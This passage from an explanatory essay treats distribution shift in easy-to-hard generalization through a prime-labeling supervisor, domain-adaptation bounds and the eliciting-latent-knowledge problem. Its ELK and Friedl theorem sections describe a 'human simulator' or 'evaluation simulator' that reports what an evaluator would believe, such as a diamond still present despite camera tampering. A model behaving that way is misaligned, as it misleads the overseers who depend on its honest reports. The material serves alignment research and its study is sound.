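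Johansson and colleagues conclude that the probabilities agree in general only if one can recover x from z. Tasche proves that weaker conditions are enough. Covariate shift still holds for the description if, in the source, the description predicts the label as well as the full input does, and the target contains no inputs that the source lacks. If the description predicts less well than the full input, covariate shift fails for at least some targets. Even replacing a measurement with whether it exceeds a threshold can destroy covariate shift, which is why Tasche calls the property "fragile".

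The remainder meets the first of Tasche's conditions because, for the easy numbers from 8 to 120, it is the number itself and so loses no information. It fails the second because the target consists entirely of numbers that the source lacks. Numbers with different true labels share a remainder only in the target, so someone who checked the remainder on easy numbers would find that it determined every label.

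If a description of the input leaves out too much, both rules undergo concept shift. This happens when the learner sees only how many digits a number has. Among three-digit numbers, the share of primes falls from 23.8% (5 of 21) in the easy region to 15.7% (138 of 879) in the hard region, and the share that the supervisor calls prime falls slightly, from 23.8% to 22.9%.

The claim that harder problems bring only covariate shift for the truth therefore requires that the inputs determine the true label. A mathematics problem usually meets this requirement if the learner gets the full text, including any definitions. A repair task does not meet it if the label is whether the code passes hidden tests, and those tests require a function name that the task never states. A learner can also discard information it was given. Johansson and colleagues study descriptions that a network learns, often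 under pressure to make the source and the target look alike. If such a network kept only remainders, the relation between what it kept and the true label would change, even though its programmers had supplied the whole number.

### The terms differ from author to author

The literature on these shifts is confusing partly because authors use the same words differently. They disagree mainly over whether the inputs may change during a concept shift. The widely used taxonomy of Moreno-Torres and colleagues, as reported by Tasche, requires that either the inputs or the overall label frequencies stay the same. It puts changes that fit none of its definitions in a category called "other shift". The example of the company with two groups of labelers would belong there, because the company's numbers and its method change together.

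Posterior drift usually carries the same restriction. *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Regression* (Cai and Pu, 2024) uses "covariate shift" to mean one regression function with two input distributions, and "posterior drift" to mean two functions with one input distribution. Scott allows both changes at once under the name "covariate shift with posterior drift", but keeps the condition on annotators that systematic errors violate. Somerstep and colleagues define posterior drift simply as a change in the label given the input, although their own model holds the inputs fixed.

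*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes concept shift as a change in the boundaries between classes, and notes that the inputs sometimes change as well. It warns that no method can withstand arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels. The boundary between prime and composite stays the same for harder numbers, so this warning doesn't apply to their true labels. The difficulty is that the training data contain none of these numbers.

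The term "real concept drift" has been used with opposite meanings. Cai and Wei use it in the common way, for a change over time in the label given the input. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) uses it in a footnote as a synonym for covariate shift. Readers can check the equation that accompanies any of these terms to see which meaning is intended.

### Supervision drift in gene data

A newer term is supervision drift. Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, define it as

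P(y | x, c) ≠ P(y | x, c′)

where c and c′ are two contexts, such as two laboratories or two dates, and y is an indirect label that stands in for something nobody has measured. The inequality is the one for concept shift. The new name emphasizes that the label is a proxy, so its relation to the inputs can change even if the underlying truth doesn't.

The researchers tested the idea on experiments with Cas13d, a molecular tool that cuts RNA. The inputs gave the abundance of each of about 252,000 transcripts (RNA copies of genes) in a sample. Nobody had measured how well the tool worked on each transcript, so they used the difference between the Day 7 and Day 2 responses in the human cell line HEK293FT as a substitute label. They computed this label once for each transcript and used it in every test, so only the inputs changed.

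The table gives their results for ridge regression, a simple linear method. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value means worse than that. The rank correlation measures how well the model orders the transcripts.

| Training inputs | Test inputs | R² | Rank correlation | R², recomputed labels | Rank correlation, recomputed labels |
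|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEK293FT, Day 2 | HEK293FT, Day 2 | 0.356 | 0.442 | 0.051 | 0.205 |
| K562 (another cell line), Day 2 | HEK293FT, Day 2 | 0.331 | 0.399 | −0.227 | −0.205 |
| HEK293FT, Day 2 | HEK293FT, Day 7 | −0.145 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.064 |

With the original labels, the model did almost as well when trained on the other cell line, but it failed when the test inputs came from Day 7. Two decision-tree methods, which are more flexible, failed in the same way, with R² values of −0.322 and −0.155. Shoeibi and colleagues attribute the failure to supervision drift, because the correlation between a transcript's abundance and its label was −0.468 on Day 2 and −0.001 on Day 7.

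The relation between inputs and labels clearly changed, but no supervisor changed their standards or made more mistakes. Each transcript had the same label in every test, while the measurement used as input changed. The result is therefore an example of an incomplete description, because a transcript's abundance means something different on Day 7 and the inputs didn't include the day.

Some of the change may come from how the label is calculated. The label is a Day 7 value minus a Day 2 value, so a high Day 2 measurement tends to go with a low label. A Day 7 measurement has no such built-in tendency.

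The researchers also tried adding the context to the inputs, and the results were the same to three decimal places. This is weak evidence about whether the context matters, because each model had trained in a single context. The added input never varied during training, so the model could learn nothing from it.

The recomputed labels cast more doubt on the contrast between cell lines and time. To rule out leakage, Shoeibi and colleagues recomputed the labels from transcripts that did not appear in the evaluation, and they report that the pattern of results stayed the same. The model still predicted a little within one context. But transfer across cell lines also turned negative, and for ridge regression it was worse than transfer over time. So the finding that the relation survives a change of cell line depends on how the labels were made. The study also covers only one data set and gives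 no uncertainty intervals, as Shoeibi and colleagues acknowledge.

The experiment also doesn't rank its problems by difficulty or compare the proxy labels with true ones, so it can't show a supervisor becoming less accurate, as the prime-number supervisor does after 120.

### Which labels, which description, which shift

The table lists the cases for the prime numbers.

| Labels | What the learner sees | Shift |
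|---|---|---|
| True labels on easy and hard numbers | The number | Covariate shift |
| Supervisor's labels on easy and hard numbers | The number | Covariate shift |
| Supervisor's labels on easy numbers, true labels on hard ones | The number | Covariate shift, because the easy labels are all true |
| Supervisor's labels compared with true labels, both on hard numbers | The number | Concept shift, with 63 of 880 labels different |
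| Careful staff on easy numbers, hurried crew on hard ones | The number | Concept shift, because the two groups would label 91 differently |
| True labels on easy and hard numbers | Remainder after division by 210 | Concept shift |
| Supervisor's labels on easy numbers from 8 up and on hard numbers | Remainder after division by 210 | Covariate shift |
| True labels throughout, or supervisor's labels throughout | Number of digits | Concept shift in both cases |

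## Why easy data cannot tell the two rules apart

The definition of a prime and the supervisor who divides by 2, 3, 5 and 7 give the same labels to the numbers from 2 to 120. A model trained on those numbers must still label 121, where the two rules differ. The easy labels provide no evidence about which rule it should follow there.

Bayes' rule makes this precise. Suppose someone wants to know whether the labels in a data set follow f or s. Then

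posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds compare how probable f and s seem before the data arrive, and the posterior odds compare them afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed labels if they follow f, divided by their probability if they follow s:

Λ = Π 1[yᵢ = f(xᵢ)] / Π 1[yᵢ = s(xᵢ)]

Both products run over all the examples.

Both rules match the label of every easy number, so every factor is 1 and Λ = 1. Someone who initially thought f nine times as probable as s will still think so after seeing all 119 labels. Repeating each number a thousand times would put 119,000 factors of 1 in each product, and the ratio would still be 1.

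Random labeling errors don't help tell the two rules apart. Suppose the labeler writes down the wrong answer 1% of the time, whatever the number, and 2 of the 119 labels are wrong. The probability of these labels is 0.99¹¹⁷ · 0.01² under both f and s.

Neural networks don't usually calculate odds, but the two rules also tie on the average loss that training minimizes. On correctly labeled easy problems, R̂(f) = R̂(s) = 0.

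Easy data do rule out other candidates. The hurried crew who divide only by 2, 3 and 5 would call 49 prime, so the correct label for 49 refutes their rule. Ruling out such rules makes f more probable, which is easily mistaken for evidence against s. Suppose someone starts with 45% on f, 5% on s and 50% on rules that the easy labels refute. Afterwards f has 90% and s has 10%. Both probabilities have doubled, so the odds are still 9 to 1.

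Holding back some easy problems for a final test does not help either, because f and s both get 100% on them. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors with equally good test results in the training domain, and shows that such predictors can behave very differently once in use. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, conclude that the source data alone give no sufficient reason to prefer any one of these predictors.

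Each of the 880 hard numbers could get either label without contradicting an easy one, so 2⁸⁸⁰ rules (a 265-digit number) fit the easy data perfectly. The training method's existing preferences, such as a preference for simple rules, must determine which one the model follows.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

Christiano described this ambiguity in his 2021 post *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. His example is a model whose job is to make money and which also answers questions about the world, such as why Alice has just wired $1,000 to the owner's bank account. Developers train the model's answers on the questions that people can answer reliably, which Christiano calls the naive training strategy.

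The hope is that the model learns to report the information it uses to do its job. If it bought a stock because it predicted a merger, it should mention the merger when asked. But it could instead learn to predict how a person would answer. Both policies do well in training, but the second gives bad answers to questions that people couldn't have answered on their own. Christiano had the impression that many optimistic machine-learning researchers expected the first outcome, while many alignment researchers were very skeptical of the whole approach.

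Later that year, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, introduced the names researchers still use for the two policies. Its example is a vault that holds a diamond. One model, the predictor, takes a sequence of actions by the vault's machinery and predicts what the camera will show. A second model, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

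People can't label the cases in which a capable system carries out a plan too complicated for them to follow. So the report first considers training the reporter on simpler cases, in which a weak system runs the vault and any tampering with the camera is obvious. Two reporters would answer all of these correctly:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether that is in the vault or in a robber's bag.
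- The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

Suppose a robber takes the diamond and the camera shows a fake. The translator answers that the diamond is gone, because the predictor had to represent the theft to predict the picture correctly. The simulator answers that it is still there. Both had the same loss in training, and Christiano and colleagues don't think it is obvious which one training would find.

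Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* shows the difference between the two rules with two worlds that look identical on camera, although the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both worlds, while a direct translator gives different answers.

The human simulator corresponds to the supervisor's rule s, but the direct translator doesn't quite correspond to the true rule f. Suppose a model tests numbers by dividing by every prime up to 13. It would find the factor 11 in 121, so a direct translator would report that 121 is composite and a human simulator would report that it is prime. But the model would miss the factor 17 in 289 (17 · 17), so the direct translator would honestly but wrongly report that 289 is prime.

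Christiano and colleagues want training methods that work even in the worst case, so they reject a method once they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails. The vault is such a situation, because training on easy questions there can produce a human simulator. The example doesn't show how often this would happen, and they also consider it plausible at first sight that the training would produce the direct translator.

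### A theorem about perfect feedback

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the argument as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example of easy-to-hard generalization, a model is trained to predict whether code is correct, using snippets that a human engineer has labeled without error. The model then has to judge adversarial code, whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice. The training labels don't determine whether it will predict correctness or the engineer's verdict, because both policies are optimal on the training snippets.

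The proof uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with arrows that show what influences what and special nodes for an agent's decisions and rewards. In the code example, Y is whether the code is correct, D is the model's answer and E is the evaluator's verdict. The model's reward is 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise. The reward can't depend directly on Y when the evaluator has no access to Y.

An agent is robustly capable on a set of distributions if it earns the highest possible expected reward on each of them. A training environment has goal-environment ambiguity if two different reward functions make exactly the same policies optimal on every training distribution.

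Suppose one reward function gives a reward of 1 for the label f(n), and another gives a reward of 1 for the label s(n). The easy numbers are ambiguous because both functions have the same best policy up to 120, which is to call the primes prime and the composites composite. At 121, the first function rewards "composite" and the second rewards "prime".

Friedl and colleagues call an agent that always answers with the evaluator's best guess an evaluation simulator. This is the human simulator under a broader name, since an evaluator need not be a person. Their Theorem 5.2 has three premises:

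1. The training reward follows the evaluator's best guess.
2. The evaluator never makes a mistake on the training distributions, but does on at least one other distribution.
3. The training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions.

The conclusion is that the strategy may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof uses an agent that is optimal everywhere for the reward function that scores answers by whether they match the evaluator's. The evaluator is always right on the training distributions, so the agent is also optimal there for the reward function that scores answers by whether they are true. It is therefore one of the robustly capable agents that the strategy does not distinguish between, so the strategy may output it. On the distribution where the evaluator errs, the agent gives the evaluator's wrong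 answer.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. A strategy counts as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, the training algorithm may output either of them. The word "may" is already in the premise, and the proof adds that the evaluation simulator is one of the possible outputs. The theorem assigns no probability to that outcome. It would hold even if every actual training run produced an honest agent, as long as the developers couldn't know this in advance.

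The abstract makes a broader claim than the theorem because it leaves out the premise of indifference. It states that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behavior "with certainty produces an honest agent". The premise matters because a training algorithm can score models only on their behavior and still find some functions much more readily than others. If a particular algorithm were shown to always find f before s, the theorem wouldn't apply to it. But an algorithm could also find s more readily than f.

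Requiring better performance doesn't remove the indifference. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a strategy that keeps training until the agent reaches some level of capability. It isn't indifferent between an agent that reaches that level and one that doesn't. But on easy problems, the honest agent and the evaluation simulator both reach any level the developers can set.

In the paper's formal model, evaluators err because they lack information. The model assumes that everyone makes the best possible use of the information they have, and it ignores differences in mathematical skill. Whether 121 is prime depends only on the number itself, so such an evaluator would never get it wrong. The model therefore doesn't cover the supervisor who divides by four primes. But the argument still applies to this supervisor, because the core of the proof requires only an evaluator who is right throughout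 training and wrong somewhere else, whatever the reason.

Two more assumptions by Friedl and colleagues make the problem easier than it might be in practice. The first is that an honest answer is the one most probable according to the agent's own model of the world. They prove that honest answers are also true if the agent is capable enough and its observations determine the answer. The second is that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. Christiano and colleagues worry about agents for which this fails, such as a predictor whose internal state contains nothing that clearly corresponds to a diamond.

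### Mistakes that a model can learn

The two rules fit the training data equally well only if the labels are perfect. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, then by Theorem 5.1 every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. This is stronger than concluding that such an agent may be one, and the theorem doesn't assume indifference.

A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent can observe, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. This makes systematic errors learnable, but not occasional random slips. When labeling training data, the supervisor who divides by four primes will label 121 "prime" every time, so an agent must also answer "prime" to earn the highest possible reward.

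The likelihood ratio supports the same conclusion. If 1% of labels are random slips, a single label of "prime" for 121 has a probability of 99% under s and 1% under f, so it multiplies the odds in favor of s by 99.

Christiano and colleagues had already noted that a human simulator can copy any systematic error and so achieve a lower loss than the direct translator. They think some errors would be tolerable if the training method already favors the translator. For example, if 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be acceptable. They suggest penalizing an answer only when people are confident that another is clearly better, and using a separate model to point out where people might be wrong.

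Theorem 5.1 applies only to agents whose behavior is exactly optimal for the training reward, and it holds for almost all environments that meet some technical conditions. Real training usually stops short of that optimum. In the weak-to-strong experiments of Burns and colleagues, the larger models did not copy all of their supervisors' errors.

### How many true labels separate the rules?

A true label separates f from s only if the problem lies in the disagreement set. The number 121 is in that set, and its true label is "composite". If true labels never contain slips, this label has probability 1 under f and 0 under s, so one example refutes s. If 1% of them are slips, the example multiplies the odds in favor of f by 99, and a second one, such as 143, raises the factor to 9,801.

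The true label of 122 has no such effect, because both rules label it composite. The 817 hard numbers that the supervisor labels correctly are as useless as the easy ones for choosing between f and s.

Suppose someone draws hard numbers at random and has a reliable expert label them. If a share p of the numbers lies in the disagreement set, the chance that k independent draws include at least one of them is

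1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For the numbers from 121 to 1000, p is 63/880, or about 7.2%. The chance first reaches 95% at k = 41. Drawing only from the 201 hard numbers that the supervisor labels prime takes fewer labels, because all 63 mistakes are among them. Then p is 63/201, or about 31%, and 8 labels are enough.

More careful supervisors are harder to tell apart from the truth. The table shows how many true labels are needed for a 95% chance of at least one disagreement. In each row, the hard region runs from the supervisor's first mistake to 1000.

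| Supervisor divides by | First mistake | Hard numbers | Disagreement set | Labels needed, drawing from all hard numbers | Labels needed, drawing from those called prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5, 7 | 121 | 880 | 63 | 41 | 8 |
| 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 | 169 | 832 | 43 | 57 | 11 |
| 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 | 289 | 712 | 27 | 78 | 14 |

For small p, the number of labels needed is roughly 3/p. If a supervisor errs on one hard problem in a thousand, that means 2,995 random labels.

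The same labels can also test a finished model. A model that follows s exactly gets 92.8% of the hard numbers right, so it would make about three mistakes on average in a test of 41 random ones. Someone who looked only at the score might take these for ordinary errors. Recognizing supervisor imitation requires checking whether the model's wrong answers are the ones the supervisor would have given.

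Refuting s also doesn't establish f. The label for 121 also fits the rule of a supervisor who divides by 11 as well. A better choice is 961 (31 · 31), because every supervisor who divides only by smaller primes would call it prime, so its true label refutes all of these shortcuts at once. But that label still fits a rule that follows s everywhere except at 961, and a model that can memorize single examples might learn that rule.

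### Finding the disagreements without knowing the truth

The figure of 8 labels depends on knowing that this supervisor's only mistakes are calling composite numbers prime. We know this because the example specifies the supervisor's shortcut. When the supervisor is a human engineer or a weaker model, developers usually don't know which shortcut it uses or which of its labels to distrust.

The figure of 41 depends on a weaker assumption about the supervisor but a stronger one about the expert, who must be able to label every number drawn. Suppose the expert can confirm that a number is composite only by finding a factor of 2, 3, 5 or 7, and sets aside any number without one. The expert can then correctly label up to 679 hard numbers, but none of them is in the disagreement set. Leaving out the problems that nobody can settle may therefore remove the ones that would distinguish the two rules.

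Asking several people doesn't necessarily help either. The careful staff and the hurried crew label 91 differently, so anyone who compared their labels would notice a problem. But two supervisors who both divide only by 2, 3, 5 and 7 will agree that 121 is prime, and comparing their labels won't reveal the error.

A better labeler refutes the old supervisor's rule but introduces a new one. A supervisor who also divides by 11 can supply true labels up to 168, but those labels fit the new shortcut just as well as they fit f.

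Christiano and colleagues encounter this problem repeatedly in their vault example. They first propose having a person operate the machinery, try to fool human observers, and then label what really happened. If the operator exploits a software flaw that the observers don't think of, the operator's label will be correct, but a simulation of the observers would give the wrong answer. However, a reporter could instead simulate a more thorough person who checks for every flaw that people could think of. That reporter would match the operator's labels and still miss tampering that relies on physics unknown to people.

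They next consider AI assistants that help people learn more before labeling. But training a network might uncover some facts with less computation than it takes to explain them to people, and labels would be missing wherever those facts matter. Their last proposal is for people to adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the videos, but that model might not include familiar things like diamonds. They conclude that better data alone won't be enough in the worst case, and that the training method needs a built-in preference for the direct translator.

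In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to create such a preference, and received 197 proposals. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because the translator distinguishes worlds that look the same on camera. But a reporter could also earn that reward by choosing at random among the worlds that fit the video. The center paid out $274,000 and described counterexamples to all the main families of proposals.

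Another approach is to tell the model how reliable its evaluator is. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. The reward for approving a wrong answer was a "suggestibility" score between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was. After training, the researchers set the described suggestibility to 0%, a level never used in training. The model then approved 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. Results varied widely, and three of the nine runs failed to improve.

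Training in this experiment went beyond easy problems and included feedback that distinguished the two rules. Rejecting a wrong answer always earned 1, so whenever the suggestibility score was below 1, the model earned more for the truth than for agreeing with the user. If every evaluator had given correct feedback on every problem, as happens in the easy region, the descriptions would not have affected the rewards and the model could have ignored them.

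Some methods search for likely disagreements automatically. Lee and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on cows on grass and camels on sand, which could learn to recognize either the animal or the background. The label of one cow in a desert would show which is right. Their method trains a network with several outputs that must all fit the labeled data but make statistically independent predictions on unlabeled target images. It then requests labels for the images on which the outputs differ most, and keeps the output that does best. In tests where the misleading feature matched the label perfectly in training, the method did better with 4 target labels than two other methods did with 128.

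Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, name easy-to-hard generalization as a case where this kind of ambiguity matters. They note that the method of Lee and colleagues works best when the candidate rules disagree on about half of the target data. Their own method trains the heads to disagree only on the problems where they already disagree most, and the user sets a lower bound on how often the true candidate rules differ. A version with the bound set at 50% did poorly when the actual rate was lower. They tested rates from 10% to 100%. The prime example falls below that range, since f and s differ on only 7.2% of the hard numbers.

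The search can also miss s. *Unraveling the key components of OOD generalization via diversification* reports that how well these methods work depends on matching the learning algorithm to the unlabeled data. Using the second-best algorithm lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points in standard experiments, and adding more heads didn't solve the problem.

Even a successful search only produces a list of problems to label. Almost anyone can identify a cow in a desert. But if the search picks out 121 and only the supervisor who divides by four primes is available to label it, the supervisor will label it "prime", and the method will keep the head that follows s.

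## What covariate shift guarantees and what it leaves open

When problems get harder but the rule that determines their correct labels stays the same, a model doesn't have to give up accuracy on easy problems to gain accuracy on hard ones. The true rule f makes no mistakes on either range, 2 to 120 or 121 to 1000, so it is the best function for both.

Concept shift can force a trade-off. The careful staff and the hurried crew label 91 differently, so no single function can match both labels.

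The guarantee also holds when the input does not fully determine the label. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) derives this for models that output a probability p(y | x) for each label, with the loss −log p(y | x). For any input x, the model's expected loss exceeds that of the true probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is never negative. The true probabilities therefore minimize the expected loss for each input, and so for any average over inputs, whether the inputs come from P or Q.

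The converse fails, because a rule that is best on easy numbers can be bad on hard ones. The supervisor's rule s is one example. Another is a rule that matches f up to 120 and then reverses every label, so it is wrong about every hard number.

Good performance on the source carries over to the target if only one function in the model's family fits the source. Suppose y is always a fixed multiple of x, and the training inputs lie between 0 and 1. The data then determine the multiple, and therefore the value of y at x = 10. For linear regression with noise, Tian shows that the excess error on the target shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of source examples. This works because the relation is assumed to be linear everywhere. If the family contains both f and s, more easy examples don't help, because the likelihood ratio between f and s stays at 1.

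### When training examples need weights

A model whose family lacks the true rule may still face a trade-off. Suppose it can choose only between two crude rules for recognizing primes:

| Rule | Mistakes from 2 to 30 (29 numbers) | Mistakes from 31 to 120 (90 numbers) |
|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers are prime, even numbers composite | 6 | 25 |
| Every number is composite | 10 | 20 |

Suppose the source draws 90% of its numbers from the lower range and 10% from the upper, and the target reverses these shares. The odd-number rule then has a lower error rate on the source (21.4% against 33.3%) but a higher one on the target (27.1% against 23.4%). Ordinary training on the source would still pick the odd-number rule, even though every label is correct.

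Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying each example's loss by w(x) = Q(x)/P(x). Here the weight is 1/9 in the lower range and 9 in the upper. The weighted average over the source then equals the ordinary average over the target:

Σ P(x) · [Q(x)/P(x)] · ℓ(h(x), f(x)) = Σ Q(x) · ℓ(h(x), f(x))

*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) showed that these weights are optimal for large samples when the model is misspecified, meaning that its family doesn't contain the true relation. If the family does contain it and the source data are enough to identify it, training finds it without the weights.

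Weighting reduces precision because a few examples account for most of the total weight. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is to divide the number of examples by the average squared weight, which is about 8.1 here. By that rule, 1,000 weighted examples give about as much precision as 123 drawn directly from the target.

The method fails on the easy and hard regions of the prime example. An easy number has probability 1/119 under P and 0 under Q, so its weight is 0. A hard number has probability 0 under P and 1/880 under Q, so its weight would require dividing by zero. The weighted training loss is therefore 0 for every function, including one that labels every number prime, so the 119 correct labels have no effect on training. Weighting requires support overlap, meaning that every kind of target problem must also occur in the source with positive probability.

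Even with overlap, weighting can do harm if the labels change too. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows this with points on a line from 0 to 1. In one version of the example, the source points are spread evenly, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. The model can choose only a threshold, below which it assigns label 1 and above which it assigns label 0. The target contains only points from 0.9 to 1.

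Unweighted training puts the threshold at 0.7, which misclassifies 10% of the source and labels every target point 0. Weighting cuts the target error from 100% to 0 if the target follows the source's labeling rule, but raises it from 0 to 100% if the target's labels are flipped. A learner without target labels has the same data in both cases.

### A bound that allows for two labeling rules

Another approach is to bound how much worse a function can do on the target than on the source. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a bound that allows the labeling rule to change as well as the inputs. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, trace it to work from 2007 and describe it as the first result to relate a function's errors on two domains. Let f_P be the source's labeling rule and f_Q the target's.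 For every function h,

error_Q(h) ≤ error_P(h) + d₁(P, Q) + min{ E_P|f_P − f_Q| , E_Q|f_P − f_Q| }

The distance d₁(P, Q) is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of inputs. The last term is the average disagreement between the two labeling rules, measured on the source or the target, whichever gives the smaller average.

The proof starts with the error of h on the target, measured against f_Q, and makes two replacements. Replacing the target's inputs with the source's changes this error by at most d₁. Then replacing f_Q with f_P, now on source inputs, changes it by at most the average disagreement between f_P and f_Q on the source. If the replacements are made in the opposite order, the disagreement is averaged over the target instead. Both orders give valid bounds, so one may take the smaller.

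In the prime example, f_P is s and f_Q is f. The set of numbers from 2 to 120 has probability 1 under P and 0 under Q, so the distance is 2, its maximum. The rules never disagree on easy numbers, so the last term is 0, even though they disagree on 7.2% of the hard ones. For a model that follows s exactly, the bound is

0 + 2 + 0 = 2

An error rate can't exceed 100%, so this bound rules nothing out. A slightly more careful proof halves the distance term, but the bound is still 100%.

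The last term would still be 0 if the supervisor mislabeled every number above 120, so the zero is not evidence that the supervisor is reliable. The bound would also still be 2, because the distance term already allows for any error on inputs that the source lacks.

More easy data doesn't solve the problem either. In *Lecture 2*, Tian (2024) states a version of the bound that includes the number n of source examples. One term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the terms for the distance and the disagreement don't depend on n.

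### The joint error

The distance d₁ considers every possible set of inputs, including sets that make no difference to any function the model could learn. Ben-David and colleagues' second bound replaces it with a distance that depends on the model's family of functions, H. For each pair of functions h and h′ in H, one compares how often they disagree on the source and on the target. The H-delta-H divergence is twice the largest difference:

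d_HΔH(P, Q) = 2 · max |P(h ≠ h′) − Q(h ≠ h′)|

Apart from a term for sampling error, the bound is then

error_Q(h) ≤ error_P(h) + ½ · d_HΔH(P, Q) + λ

where the joint error λ is the smallest value of error_P(h*) + error_Q(h*) that any single function h* in H achieves.

The proof compares h with h*, the hypothesis that achieves λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on the target at most ½ · d_HΔH more often than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding h*'s target error, the source errors of h and h*, and ½ · d_HΔH gives the bound.

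This bound can be informative even when the source and the target share no inputs. The table applies it to a model that follows s, using three different families:

| Functions in H | Half the divergence | Joint error λ | Bound on the error of s |
|---|---|---|---|
| s only | 0% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| f and s | 7.2% | 0% | 7.2% |
| Every possible rule | 100% | 0% | 100% |

When the family H contains only f and s, the bound equals the actual error of s. If H contains every possible rule, the bound is uninformative again, because some pairs of rules agree on all easy numbers and disagree on all hard ones. Restricting H to s alone reduces the divergence to 0 but moves the 7.2% into λ.

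Someone without labels for the hard numbers can calculate the divergence from the numbers themselves, but cannot calculate λ. If H contains only s, λ is 0 when the hard labels follow s and 7.2% when they follow f, but the easy labels are the same in both cases. Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation*, note that estimating the joint error requires labeled data from both domains. Most of the bounds in the survey by Redko and colleagues contain a term that cannot be estimated.

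The sampling term can also be large. It depends on the VC dimension of H, which is the largest number of inputs that the functions in H can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of 10 and 100,000 unlabeled problems from each distribution, the term adds about 20 percentage points at 95% confidence. With a VC dimension of one million, it stays above 100 percentage points until there are more than 600 million problems from each. Burns and Steinhardt (2021) argue in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* that these bounds are probably vacuous in practice.

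But an empty bound doesn't mean that a model will fail, as an early experiment on tagging words with their parts of speech shows. In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2007), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues trained taggers on financial news and tested them on biomedical abstracts, using three ways to describe each word in its context. They estimated the distance between the domains by training a classifier to tell them apart, where a distance of 2 means perfect separation.

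| Description | Training loss | Estimated distance | Error on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random combinations of features | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Combinations based on features common in both domains | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

The random combinations made the two domains look alike but lost the information the tagger needed. With the original features, the distance between the domains was close to its maximum, yet the tagger did only slightly worse than the best tagger.

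Johansson and colleagues discuss a case with no support overlap. The source contains plain images of handwritten digits, and the target contains digits laid over random color photographs. Earlier researchers had trained only on the plain digits and reached more than 55% accuracy on the target, where random guessing would give about 10%. Training on labeled target images gave more than 95%.

### Two possible truths, one set of data

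Since these bounds describe the worst case, a cleverer algorithm might seem able to avoid it by studying unlabeled hard problems. The impossibility theorems of Ben-David and colleagues rule this out. They consider three assumptions:

- Covariate shift holds.
- The H-delta-H divergence is small.
- The joint error is small.

The last two assumptions together are enough for learning to succeed, even with the simplest algorithm. With covariate shift and only one of them, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed.

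In the construction for a small divergence, the source contains the odd numbers from 1 to 999, all labeled 0, and the target contains the even numbers from 2 to 1000. The model again chooses a threshold. Two thresholds disagree only on the numbers between them, and any such range contains almost equal shares of the odd and even numbers. The divergence is therefore at most 0.004 on its scale from 0 to 2.

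Now suppose that the even numbers either all have the label 0 or all have the label 1. Covariate shift holds in both cases because no number is both odd and even, so no number changes its label. The learner receives the same labeled odd numbers and unlabeled even numbers in both cases, so it can't tell which case it is in. Any label it gives an even number is right in one case and wrong in the other. Its error rates on the even numbers in the two cases therefore add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more.

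For the theorem with a small joint error, Ben-David and colleagues modify their example of the line from 0 to 1. Between 0.9 and 1, the source contains only every other point, all labeled 1, and the target contains the points in between. The target labels may be all 1 or all 0. A threshold at 1 fits the first case and a threshold at 0.7 fits the second, and neither misclassifies more than 20% of the source. Narrowing the stretches near the end of the line can make this share arbitrarily small. In both cases, then, some function does well on both the source and the target, but the learner can't tell which function that is.

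The prime example has the same structure on a smaller scale. If the family contains f and s, the joint error is 0 whichever gives the hard labels. Any label for one of the 63 numbers in the disagreement set is wrong under one of the two rules. So however much easy data a learner has, it will make at least 32 mistakes on the 880 hard numbers under f or under s.

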